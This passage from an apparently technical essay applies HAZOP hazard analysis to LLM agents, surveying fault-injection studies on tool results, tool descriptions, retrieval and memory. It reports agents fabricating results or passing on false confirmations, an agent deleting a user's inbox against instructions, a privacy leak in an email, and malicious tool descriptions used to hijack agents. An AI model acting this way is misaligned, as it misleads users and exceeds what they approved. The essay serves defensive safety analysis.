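| Final message | Subtle wrong value | The message tells the user that Bob has agreed to 3 PM | The model treats a sent email as an accepted invitation | The user relies on a meeting that Bob may not attend | Only in part: the log contains no reply from Bob, but a program would have to interpret the sentence |

The leak is in this table because Doshi and colleagues had already described it, so its presence is not evidence that a team starting from a blank worksheet would have thought of it. The rows about approval and the final message are better evidence because neither comes from the two requirements.

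The rows on format, recipients, order and timing have mostly definite answers. In each case the scaffold has a second record to compare with the model's output, such as a schema, an attendee list, a log or a clock. The row with the wrong Bob also shows what confused Pumfrey's team. The email tool accepts any valid address, so it cannot detect the error, but a scaffold that compared the address with the attendee list would. A useful worksheet entry would record that the error is detectable and that the three-tool design, as described, does not include the check.

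Filling in the cells also exposes gaps in the written intent. In the example conversation, the agent asks before moving the meeting, but neither requirement covers approval, so the team could not say whether an unapproved move is a deviation. REQ2 requires prompt notification but sets no time limit. SPEC2 replaces "promptly" with an order of calls, which a program can check, but an email sent an hour after the update still satisfies it if no other call comes between them.

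The team finds a more serious flaw in SPEC2 when considering a failed update. Taken literally, the specification applies to every `update_event` call, including one that returns an error, so an agent that obeyed it would email Bob about a change that never happened. REQ2 avoids this problem because it applies only when the agent has updated an event. Fixing SPEC2 takes only a few words, and engineers mainly hope a HAZOP will find such flaws before anyone writes code.

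A missing flow is harder to find than a faulty one, because guidewords apply to flows already on the diagram. Doshi and colleagues suggest that an agent might negotiate over email, but none of the three tools can read a reply. If Bob answers that he is busy at 3 PM, the agent will not find out unless the user passes the answer on. No guideword leads to this problem, but a team could still notice it at step 3, when someone describes what the email is for and another person asks where the answer goes.

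### Whether the written requirement catches the leak

A person who compared the leaking email with REQ1 would almost certainly reject the email. The appointment is a personal reason for the change, and personal reasons are REQ1's example of what to leave out.

A program that applied the first half of REQ1 as a list of permitted fields could let the email through, because "STD treatment appointment" is an event title and REQ1 permits titles without specifying which event they may come from. If REQ1 allowed only the details of the event that moved, a search for the appointment's title would catch this email. The same search would miss "I have to be at the clinic at noon", which reveals nearly as much without using any word of the title.

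The two halves of REQ1 can also conflict. Suppose the user had typed a private note about Bob's performance into the description of the work meeting. The first half permits sharing the description, the second half excludes private information, and the wording doesn't establish which takes priority. A reviewer could use common sense to decide, but a team that records "complies with REQ1" as a safeguard would be relying on that unwritten judgment.

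SPEC1 states the intent better. Bob is not attending the medical appointment, so all of its details must be kept from him, however the email is worded, and nobody has to judge how sensitive the appointment is. The phrase about derived information is harder to apply, because the model read all the events in one context and the log does not show which of them influenced a given sentence. "Something came up at noon" might derive from the appointment or be a stock phrase.

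On the strictest reading, even the new time is derived information, since the agent chose 3 PM because noon was taken. SPEC1 would then forbid the email that SPEC2 requires. Doshi and colleagues let users confirm privacy labels, which could resolve the conflict. But someone still has to decide how much Bob may infer from an ordinary notice that a meeting has moved, which is a separate problem from enforcing that limit. The decision is part of the design intent, and a HAZOP team would have to get it from the agent's owner before they could interpret the cell.

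### Why subtle errors dominate in text

A coarse error is a message that the system's checks reject, and a subtle error is one that they accept although it violates the design intent. Engineers can turn subtle errors into coarse ones by adding checks that reject them.

This works well for the structured parts of the calendar agent. For the recipient, $A$ starts as all valid email addresses, and the attendee list reduces it to Bob's. A one-hour meeting could start at any of 48 half-hour slots in a day. Requiring meetings to fall between 9 AM and 5 PM leaves 15, and the appointment at noon rules out three more. Any of the remaining 12 might be inconvenient, but less so than 3 AM.

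$A$ does not shrink in the same way for the body of the email, because the schema requires only that the body be text. $A$ therefore contains every possible email, and almost every error is subtle. Banning the appointment's title removes the emails that contain those words but leaves all the paraphrases. Programmers can't write down $I$ either, because whether a sentence is acceptable depends on who reads it and what they already know. "I have an appointment" could be harmless to most colleagues but revealing to one who has seen the user outside the clinic.

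A second language model could read the draft and judge whether it reveals anything private. Doshi and colleagues point out that such a model may not recognise from an appointment's title that it is sensitive, and may block harmless emails. The second model can reduce leaks, but its answer is still a model's output and does not make the intent checkable in the sense used here.

SHARD is least helpful for wrong values. Pumfrey gives several prompts for omission, such as a message that is partly missing, one that fails once and one that fails at regular intervals. He found no generic prompts for wrong values, because these errors depend too much on the application. An analyst of the email body therefore has only the word "value" as a prompt for the cell where most of the possible errors are.

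Wrong values were also among the worst problems in the mammography robot, where Stefanakos and colleagues found that incorrect posture measurements, movement scales and exposure settings were consistently associated with high hazard levels. They recommended plausibility checks, strict data types and a preview for the operator before the robot acts. The first two rely on a number having a sensible range, which an English sentence lacks. A preview could also be used with the calendar agent, since the user could read each draft before it goes out, but the user would then be doing part of the work the agent was supposed to take over.

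For a digital telephone exchange, which carries arbitrary content, Pumfrey advises analysts to study the routing and control data field by field but to treat the conversation as one item. They should assume the most critical case, that any call the exchange damages is a call to the emergency services. The same approach suits the email tool, which delivers whatever text it receives. The team would assume that any email might contain the most sensitive entry in the calendar, and would look for safeguards strong enough for that case. One would be a fixed template in which the scaffold fills in the meeting's name and its old and new times. This would make the email body checkable, but it would remove the flexibility that was the reason for using an agent.

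The rule does not suit the model, because the words in an event's title can change which tool the model calls next. A telephone exchange, by contrast, carries a conversation without acting on what the callers say. For flows into the model, treating the content as a single item would hide the causes the team is looking for.

### What "more" means for language

The standard HAZOP list includes the guideword "more", which SHARD lacks, so a team that starts from the standard list will have to decide what it means for an agent. In a pipe, "more flow" means that more of the same substance is flowing than the design specifies. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* applies the word to messages in three ways. A message may be sent more often, reach more recipients, or have higher parameter values than intended.

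The first two carry over directly. If an agent emails Bob four times about one change, or copies in the whole department, an analyst can count the emails or recipients and compare the total with the number in SPEC2. Higher values make sense for a meeting's length but not for a sentence.

The amount of data the agent reads also matters. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, added "insufficient" to its HAZOP guidewords and a "Goldilocks" property to its data safety guidance, for data whose quantity should be "not too big, not too small, but just right". To use the property, the team has to state how much data is right. The calendar agent needs the times of the events around a clash and the attendees of any meeting it might move. `list_events` returns every event in full, including its title. This is more than the task needs, but the tool's designers intended it, so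 the team should catch it at step 4, before applying any guidewords.

The length of an email can be measured too, but it has little to do with harm. A developer could limit notifications to 50 words, and the appointment's three-word title would still fit. "More" can also mean that the final message expresses more certainty than the evidence supports, which a word count can't detect. For example, "Bob has agreed" is shorter than "Bob has been told" but makes a stronger claim.

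For the leak itself, a better guideword is "as well as", which in the standard list means that the system achieves all of the design intent plus something extra. The email gave Bob the correct new time as well as the reason for it. SHARD has no close equivalent. Its prompts for commission cover a repeated message and a completely unintended one, but not an unwanted addition to a message that should have gone out. A team applying "wrong value" might also miss the leak, because everything in the email was true. Adding "as well as" to the six guidewords would add nine cells to the worksheet, for a total of 63, and they are worth the time for an agent that writes to people outside the conversation.

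## Faults in what the model reads: prompts, retrieved text and tool results

An engineer who writes "high flow" in a worksheet can usually work out the consequence from physics. If more liquid enters the column than leaves it, the level rises. In an agent, an input deviation does harm only through the model's response, which no one can calculate in advance. The team can guess the consequence, or it can use fault injection, which means introducing an error at a chosen point and recording what the agent does.

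The office assistant has four main kinds of input flow. The table gives one deviation for each and a way it could affect a later action. Notes from earlier sessions are also an input, but the agent wrote them.

| Input flow | Design intent | Example deviation | Possible later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and requests | State the goal and the rules for reaching it | Part of: the user does not say which month's invoice | The assistant picks a month and emails the wrong invoice |
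| Tool descriptions | Explain what each tool does and how to call it | Other than: the description says file search covers every folder, but it skips the archive | The assistant tells the user that the invoice does not exist |
| Retrieved text | Supply the passages that bear on the task | As well as: the search returns the invoice and an outdated copy | The assistant attaches the outdated copy |
| Tool results | Report what the tool found or did | Subtle wrong value: the email tool confirms a message it never sent | The assistant tells the user that the accountant has the invoice |

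### How one missing number spread

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, traced an input fault from start to finish. The task was to calculate how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. The correct formula is $(X - Y) \times Z$, where $X$ is the buyer's market value as a multiple of its earnings, $Y$ is the multiple it pays for the target, and $Z$ is the target's earnings. With the task's figures, the answer is $(17.1 - 4.5) \times 466 = 5{,}871.6$ million dollars.

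The researchers deleted $X$ from an outline the agent had carried over from an earlier conversation, but the number still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure, calculated $4.5 \times 466 = 2{,}097.0$, and reported the result, which is the price of the target rather than the value it adds. The request included an instruction to hold the buyer's multiples constant, but the agent treated this as irrelevant.

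Every tool worked in this run and the multiplication was correct, so an engineer scanning the log for errors would find none. Applying the guide word "part of" to the outline would lead a HAZOP team to consider a missing figure, but the team would still not know whether the agent would look it up, ask for it, or carry on without it.

### Instructions

*AgentPerturb* is structured much like a HAZOP's grid of flows and guidewords. Xu and colleagues altered one of four inputs at a time: the user's request, the procedures for the task, the context carried over from earlier conversation, or the tool contract, which tells the model how to call its tools. They corrupted each input in three ways, by removing needed information, adding irrelevant material, or making something incorrect. They tried all 12 combinations on 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and legal work, and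 25 from Toolathlon, which involves everyday software. When they removed needed information, the agent could recover by asking a simulated user.

All ten models did worse with the altered inputs. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. Among the five models with detailed results on both, faults in the procedures did the most damage on APEX-Agents. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other combination of fault and input. A team therefore can't rely on a ranking of dangerous flows from a different kind of work.

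Xu and colleagues also conclude that where information is altered matters more than how. They compared which tasks each fault damaged. The damage patterns of two faults had an average correlation of 0.45 when the faults were in the same input, 0.37 when they were of the same kind but in different inputs, and 0.39 when they shared neither. The gap between 0.45 and 0.37 is small, and its 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.15. This mildly supports going through a design flow by flow, as HAZOP does, but it is no reason to drop any guidewords.

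The "incorrect" edits were also fairly mild. Xu and colleagues had a language model write them and told it not to change the value of any number, date or amount, so many were misspelt names or wrong naming conventions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about subtle wrong values, whose cells were the hardest to fill in for the calendar agent.

The wording of an instruction can also affect the outcome, even when its intent stays the same. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) reworded 20 tasks without changing the required end result, using synonyms, reordering the requirements, and adding distractions and corrections. The success rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. A HAZOP team could treat a distraction as a case of the guideword "as well as", but no guideword would prompt the team to test a synonym, because a synonym is not a deviation.

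### Tool descriptions

The calendar agent's worksheet combined the standing instructions and the tool descriptions in one flow to keep the example short, but a real study should separate them. An outside server may supply a tool's description at the start of a session, before the agent calls any tool. A diagram that shows only calls and results will omit this flow.

Microsoft's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, first published a list of failure modes in agentic AI systems in April 2025. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven categories in June 2026. Two of them apply directly to tool descriptions. One is supply chain compromise, in which an outside component such as a plug-in or prompt template changes an agent's behaviour through natural-language instructions, without altering any program file. The other is abuse of MCP and plug-ins,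 which includes malicious descriptions and servers that override the behaviour of trusted servers.

The second category is a reason to check whether a faulty tool description also affects calls to other tools. Microsoft recommends that developers "treat natural-language tool descriptions as code" by listing them in the inventory of an agent's software, fixing their versions and monitoring them for changes.

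Tool descriptions also go wrong without an attacker. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) lists 19 issues in which tools existed in a server's code but did not reach the agent in usable form, because they were missing, duplicated, or had faulty names or parameters. According to *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a poor description may lead the model to call the wrong tool or none. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) cites earlier work in which edits to descriptions raised a tool's usage more than tenfold.

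Small edits to a tool's description may do more damage than removing the tool. Xu and colleagues analysed 67 changes to tools with one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Rewriting a description lowered the success rate by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for removing a tool and 4.3 for adding one that did not exist. In one rewrite, a file-reading tool was falsely described as able to read only certain types of file. Xu and colleagues suggest that a false description does more harm because the tool still runs and returns no error. The explanation is plausible, but the samples are small, with a net loss of four tasks from 19 rewrites, one from 19 removals and one from 23 additions.

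### Retrieved text

The design intent of retrieved text is to give the model the passages it needs, but the model often writes the search query itself. A retriever can therefore meet its specification and still return text that leads to a wrong answer.

Search tools often return extracts rather than whole documents. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026), the search tool returns the five most relevant sentences from each passage, and the agent has to call a second tool to read the rest. If the agent answers from the extracts alone, it may miss a qualification in a sentence that was left out. The guideword "part of" fits this case well, although neither tool has failed.

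"As well as" applies when the right document arrives with others that conflict with it. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that found the correct medical guideline but still gave the wrong answer. The paper attributes the error mainly to conflicts with other retrieved documents, including some that a web search had added. A worksheet should therefore not list "the retriever finds the current guideline" as a sufficient safeguard.

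Retrieved text can also be accurate but answer a different question. *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a final actual total. Its second search, for the total amount allocated, returned a later, separate transfer. The agent then wrongly added three transfers, each supported by the documents, and answered 1,100,000 taels of silver instead of 340,000.

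The worksheet would list this deviation under the retrieved text, with the model's own query as its cause. A ban on repeated searches would prevent it, but repeated searches can also help. On 18 of the study's 120 questions, the agent found the key document only in a later search, and on those questions it did much better than a system that searched once.

### Tool results

SHARD's distinction between coarse and subtle errors matters most for tool results, where a wrong number in the right format looks like a correct one. Three experiments from 2026 compared how agents handle the two kinds of error.

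*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) recorded agents working with intact tools, then repeated each run with one tool response changed. It tested five agent configurations, built on four models, against 12 faults, with ten scenarios for each fault. The faults fall into three families: failures of the tool itself, such as timeouts and refused permissions; data that is out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty; and hostile content.

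Adding up the results for each fault gives 184 passes in 200 runs for tool failures, but only 95 in 200 for bad data. All five configurations did worst on bad data. In one scenario, a user asked for India's most recent population figure and the tool returned the 2011 census count of 1.21 billion, labelled with its year. Three configurations presented this count as current, and the other two gave the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion.

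The comparison has some weaknesses. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves but adapted 36 of the 40 tool-failure scenarios from an existing benchmark, so the two families may differ in difficulty. The pass rules also differ, since an agent passes a timeout by acknowledging it but passes a contradiction only if it points out the conflict without picking a side. Each fault has only ten scenarios, and the weakest model, Llama, passed one of the ten irrelevant-answer scenarios in the main comparison but three of ten in the baseline for a later test.

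Two larger experiments make this gap more credible. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials with six models and injected one fault partway through each faulted trial. The quiet fault changed a result without changing its format, for example by moving a number by 20 to 60 percent. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents 2,100 times with injected faults, using real files and databases. They distinguished honest failures, in which the agent gave no result or reported that the data was unavailable, from fabrications, in which it presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact.

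| Experiment | Measure | Obvious fault | Plausible bad data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazumder and Lia | Runs that pass | 92% (tool failures) | 47.5% |
| Kraishan | Trials in which the agent treats the result as a problem | 91.3% (explicit errors) | 58.8% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Runs that end in fabrication | 15.3% (permission denied) | 38.3% (truncated results) |

Kraishan's agents also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so 58.8% overstates their ability to detect bad values.

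In a typical fabrication from the study by Kaynar and colleagues, a file read returned only half of the rows. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars "across all rows", when the true total was 48,750. Fabrication seems to depend on how plausible the faulty result looks. Malformed output led to fabrication in 16.4% of runs, about as often as a refused permission did.

Faults that agents notice less often do not always do more damage. In Kraishan's experiment, only a missing tool clearly reduced the share of runs that reached the expected end state. The effect of corrupted values was within the normal variation between runs. But he compared only the final state of the simulated systems, so he would not have counted a wrong figure in the agent's closing message as a failure.

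Which safeguards work also depends on the fault. When Mazumder and Lia made the scaffold retry failed calls, Llama's passes on timeouts rose from three in ten to ten in ten, but its passes on out-of-date data went from four in ten to three. Kraishan found that telling the agent in the prompt to check each result did not improve detection. Kaynar and colleagues reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs with a monitor that combined a second model with code to compare the figures in an answer with the tools' output.

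The configurations in *AgentCheck* passed 184 of 200 runs with hostile content, the same as for tool failures. The scenarios were fixed and real attackers adapt, so this result doesn't show that agents handle attacks well. Over a year of work, Microsoft's testers found that hostile instructions in outside content remained the most reliable way to compromise an agent.

### Whether larger models tolerate faults better

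If larger models coped better with bad inputs, a team could record "use a larger model" as a safeguard. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of the open model gpt-oss. They ran 25 tasks on three agent frameworks and injected faults into 450 of the 1,350 runs. To choose a realistic mix of faults, they classified 57,240 discussion threads from public MCP software projects. The resulting mix was 71.2% explicit errors, 19.1% quiet errors in content, and 9.7% delays or missing responses.

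Injecting faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, with an estimated difference of −0.009 (95% interval −0.39 to 0.37). That interval is too wide to rule out either a useful benefit or a real harm from scale, so the result does not establish the claim in the paper's subtitle that scale "does not purchase fault tolerance". Both models also come from the same family.

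*AgentPerturb* covers a wider range of models but also leaves the question open. More capable models tended to lose less of their score, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ by one point on a general capability index, yet on APEX-Agents V4-Pro lost 4.4% of its score and V4-Flash lost 46.6%. A team should therefore test the model it plans to use.

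The framework around the model may also affect how an agent responds to faults. After a failed call, one framework's agents switched to another tool 68% of the time. In the other two, agents stopped calling tools in 44% and 49% of cases and answered with what they had. The same deviation can therefore have different consequences in two frameworks that use the same model. Iannillo and colleagues describe the evidence that frameworks differ in resilience as suggestive, partly because some frameworks made more calls and so met more faults.

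A lower score does not measure how much harm a fault would cause. Most of the injected faults were permanent, so the affected tool often never worked and an honest agent could not finish the task. One agent scored zero after admitting that its map tool was unavailable and offering to try another approach. Another scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task after converting units from memory without calling any tool. Kaynar and colleagues' distinction between honest failure and fabrication is more useful for a worksheet than these scores.

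The mix of faults also does not show how often each kind occurs. People are more likely to report a crash than a wrong value, which can go unnoticed, so wrong values probably make up a larger share of faults in practice than in the project discussions.

### What the agent could have known

Suppose an agent uses an airline's tool to change a customer's flight. The tool reports success but changes nothing, and the agent tells the customer that the change is done. If the agent looked up the reservation after the tool call and saw the old flight before replying, it ignored evidence. If it didn't look, it trusted a confirmation that gave no sign of being false. A test that records only the false statement to the customer does not distinguish these two failures.

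He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, criticise fault-injection tests for missing this difference. They ran 1,191 tests with five models on simulated retail and airline tasks, using four kinds of fault. For each fault, they first showed that the agent could find contradicting evidence through its normal tools before relying on the false information. They then checked whether and when the agent found that evidence in each run.

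In the main analysis, the agent relied on the false confirmation in 101 of the 141 runs that included it.

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Runs that relied on the false confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the information | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Only 17 of the 101 failures therefore support the claim that an agent relied on false information despite seeing evidence against it. One model saw the reservation in time in all 29 of its runs, while another did so in none of its 30.

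The table suggests that looking first helps, but the agents chose whether to look, so other differences between them could explain part of the pattern. A further test by He and colleagues makes the link more convincing. When they removed a cue that prompted agents to read the reservation back, the number that saw the evidence in time fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number that relied on the false confirmation rose from 76 to all 115.

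An agent can miss an error even when it sees the evidence. To create another fault, the researchers moved a return flight to a date before the outbound flight. Both dates were in the same tool result, but the agent relied on the wrong one in all 149 runs. To catch the error, it would have had to compare the two dates, which a few lines of code could do every time.

### Filling in the consequences column

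These results change what a team should write for a deviation such as "the tool confirms an update that did not happen". The entry "agent misinforms the customer" is correct but lacks the detail needed to choose a safeguard. In 84 of the 101 failures, the agent had not seen the reservation in time, so the scaffold could read it back automatically after each update and before the agent's next message. In the other 17, the agent had the evidence but still relied on the false confirmation, so the scaffold would need to compare the reservation with the requested change and block the message if they differ.

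A useful entry would record what evidence was available, whether the agent read it before acting, and what the agent did. It should also name the model and scaffold version, since changing either could change the consequence. If no test run included the agent reading the evidence before it acted, the team should mark that case as untested.

Even with fault injection, the team must use its judgment to fill in other parts of the worksheet. The experimenters choose when a fault occurs, so their results do not show how likely it is in service. Most of these tests also introduce one fault at a time. A team that tests each row separately could miss a case included in Microsoft's new categories, in which material placed early in a session biases later steps although no single step looks abnormal.

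The team must also distinguish correcting a statement from undoing its effects. In 26 of the 27 runs in which the evidence arrived late, the agent no longer maintained the false confirmation at the end. That may be enough if the customer is still in the conversation. But if the agent first used the false information in an email to someone else, the recipient may still be relying on it after the agent has changed its answer.

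## Faults in what an agent writes to memory

A wrong note in an agent's memory can have no effect for weeks and then affect an unrelated task, whereas any harm from a wrong number returned by a tool usually follows in the same session. The note is an output of the model when the agent saves it and an input when a later session loads it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts memory that the agent keeps revising, where errors accumulate and persist, with retrieval from a fixed set of documents, where an error stays within one retrieval step. A HAZOP team may therefore find the cause of a deviation in one session's log and its consequence in another's.

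### One write and one read

Some commercial agents already keep notes of this kind. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets the company's Claude models create, read, update and delete files in a directory, which the model checks before it starts a task. The model does this through tool calls, so an analyst can draw the write and the read as ordinary flows.

Suppose the calendar agent gains such a directory and saves a note after moving the meeting with Bob to 3 PM. The model selects the new time to keep, but not the medical appointment that caused the change. It summarises this as "Meetings with Bob: move to 3 PM", and the scaffold stores the note with the date.

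A month later, another event clashes with a meeting with Bob. The scaffold retrieves the notes that mention Bob and adds them to the context, and the model has to decide how far to trust them. If it treats the note as standing permission, it will move the meeting to 3 PM without asking, although the user agreed to only one move.

The file tool and the search both worked. The error arose when the model turned a single decision into a rule. Leaving out the appointment protected the user's privacy, but the appointment was the reason the decision applied only to that day.

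### Twelve more cells

Writing to memory and reading from it add two flows to the agent's nine, so SHARD's six guidewords now give 66 cells instead of 54. The table covers eight of the twelve new cells. The other four are for early messages, such as a note saved before the user has agreed to a change, and coarse errors, such as a file that the scaffold can't open.

| Flow | Guideword | Deviation | Effect in a later task |
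|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Omission | The agent does not save the user's instruction to ask before moving client meetings | It moves a client meeting without asking |
| Write | Commission | The agent saves the title of the medical appointment | The title enters the context again and may end up in an email |
| Write | Late | The agent saves the user's new working hours after another session has loaded the old ones | The other session books a meeting outside the new hours |
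| Write | Subtle wrong value | The note turns one move to 3 PM into a general rule | The agent moves other meetings to 3 PM without asking |
| Read | Omission | The search misses the note about client meetings | The agent moves a client meeting without asking |
| Read | Commission | The search returns a note about a different Bob | The agent applies the wrong person's preferences |
| Read | Late | The search returns a note that is no longer true | The agent plans around old facts |
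| Read | Subtle wrong value | The search returns a rule without the exception on the next line | The agent applies the rule where it should not |

An agent behaves the same way whether a note was never saved or the search missed it. The two omissions need different safeguards, so the team would have to look in the memory store to choose between them.

### A shared store whose writer has stopped

The "late" row for reads has a precedent in Pumfrey's thesis. MASCOT, a family of software design notations, includes a shared data store called a pool, with one writer and any number of readers. Each write replaces the previous value, and readers take the latest value whenever they need it. If the writer stops, the readers "simply keep reading old data". In an early table of guidewords for pools, Pumfrey therefore interpreted "omission" as "no update", "commission" as "unwanted update" and "late"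 as "old data".

He allows analysts to treat a pool as a single flow or to study the write and the read separately. Studying them separately suits an agent better because it may read an entry weeks after writing it.

Pumfrey also shows how a deviation can change type as it passes through a store, for example from an omission at the write to a wrong value at the read. If one function fails to update the store, the next may read the old value and produce an output that is mathematically correct but no longer matches the real world. The same would happen if the calendar agent never saved the user's new working hours.

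The comparison is weaker when the stored item is a free-text summary. A pool holds data of a declared type, such as a vehicle's speed, and an engineer can set a maximum age after which readers must reject it. No maximum age suits a note that a user cycles to work. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but it makes the old note a bad basis for planning this week's commute.

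Chao and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios of this kind. For each, they tested whether a model recognised that the old fact no longer held, whether it rejected a request that assumed it did, and whether it used the new situation when answering an ordinary request. They evaluated models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best scored 55.2% overall. Systems often retrieved the newer message but failed to act on it, so better search would not be enough.

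Storing a claim as free text can also change how certain it seems. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) examines how memory systems turn hearsay into confident statements of fact. Its default prompt asks the model to extract "durable facts" as short standalone statements, which leaves little room for qualifications such as "probably" or "a user mentioned". An alternative prompt tells the model to keep them.

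A write to a pool overwrites the old value, whereas an agent may add a new note and leave the old one in place. The same model writes and reads the notes, so one bad note can influence the next.

### What summaries leave out

Agents also write summaries for their own use within a session. When a conversation nears the maximum length that a model can read, many scaffolds replace it with a summary, which is called compaction. In February 2026, Summer Yue asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, although the same workflow had worked for weeks in a test inbox. The test inbox was too small to expose the fault. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, Yue explained that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent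 "lost my original instruction".

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident 100 times with the open model gpt-oss-120b. No agent deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted user told the agent to continue, without approving any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the instruction not to act in only 25 sessions, and agents deleted emails in 2 of those, compared with 28 of the 75 where the summary had dropped it. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so losing the instruction explains much of the harm but not all of it.

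Across a wider set of tests, the compaction methods kept an average of 17% of such instructions. The researchers had inserted these instructions into long conversations about other things, which probably made them easier to lose. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries of 44 real coding sessions kept about 81% of users' constraints. But the summaries were about six times as likely to drop an instruction about how to work or what not to do as a description of what to build.

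A HAZOP team could respond by having the scaffold store constraints separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues tested this with a tool that extracts constraints and appends them after compaction. The tool kept more than 90% of the constraints.

### Misleading notes in MemEvoBench

*MemEvoBench*, published in April 2026, starts each case with a memory store that already contains both correct and misleading entries. It has 108 question cases, on subjects such as health, finance and privacy, and 83 workflow cases, in which agents use tools such as email. Many of the misleading entries are mostly accurate but omit a warning or generalise too far, for example by recommending a headache medicine without mentioning who should avoid it.

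Each case has three rounds of related requests. After each round, the scaffold adds the model's response to memory. In a second version, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and criticises cautious answers. The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which now have more capable successors. Another model judged whether each response was unsafe.

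The table gives averages calculated from the nine models' individual results. Some of the overall averages in the paper's text do not match those results.

| Unsafe responses | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no feedback | 76.2% | 77.5% | 75.2% |
| Questions, biased feedback | 76.2% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| Workflows, no feedback | 75.6% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Workflows, biased feedback | 74.5% | 85.6% | 90.1% |

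By the third round, biased feedback had added about ten percentage points to the unsafe rate for questions and six for workflows. The rise from round to round is harder to interpret because the requests also change. On workflows, the unsafe rates of two Qwen models without memory rose from 78.3% and 77.1% in the first round to 89.2% and 88.0% in the third, much the same as with memory. Memory made far more difference on questions, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe rate was 21–32% without it and 55–67% with it. *MemEvoBench* therefore shows that misleading notes can do harm and that biased feedback increases the harm, but it gives little evidence that errors grow without such feedback.

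### Errors that build up without an attacker

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of accumulation in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They chose 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. Each puzzle requires the solver to infer a rule from examples. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it write general lessons from them, revising its notes after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it instead summarised all the solutions in one update, it still solved every puzzle.

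Every solution was correct, so a worksheet that listed "false information enters memory" as the only cause would miss this deviation. The model had merged lessons from different kinds of problem and dropped the conditions under which they applied.

In a related test, an agent that rewrote its notes scored 43.2%. The score rose to 50.0% when the agent could not edit old notes, and to 70.0% when it also could not see them while writing new ones. With only the original records and no summaries, it scored 76.6%. The paper calls rewriting the most damaging step, but based on these scores, the influence of old notes on new ones seems to have done more damage.

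Newer models also declined when they managed their own memory. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still better than without memory. Part of each fall may be chance, because the peak is the best of many measurements.

Deleting a bad note may not remove its effects. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an agent follows a faulty rule, records what it did, and later derives the same rule from that record. Their evidence for this loop is an association between old and new rules, which does not prove that one caused the other. They also found that discarding an agent's generated guidance after each task and keeping only the records improved success in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points, compared with storing the guidance.

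### Whether a reviewer could have recognised the harm

If a person has to approve each note before the agent saves it, their ability to recognise a harmful one depends partly on what they can compare it with. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) introduced errors into an assistant's records of conversations and images. Plausible wrong values led to wrong answers in 45% of cases, compared with 2% after harmless edits to the same records. Omissions led to wrong answers in 28%, compared with 3%.

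When a wrong answer followed a wrong value in memory, the assistant cited the faulty record as evidence 97% of the time. When it checked its answers against its memory without knowing whether they were right, it found no problem in two thirds of the wrong-value cases. A person who saw only the notes would have the same difficulty. But a reviewer who also had the original conversation could spot a changed value, or a missing instruction if they looked for one.

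The misleading entries in *MemEvoBench* are harder to judge because the researchers designed each one to look reasonable on its own. An expert looking for a missing warning could find one, as the human annotators did when they checked the entries. A reviewer would have less reason to reject a true record that coffee once relieved a user's headache, but several such records together can do harm that none would do alone. No reviewer could have recognised the harm in the note about cycling to work when it was written, because the note was true and the user had not yet broken a leg.

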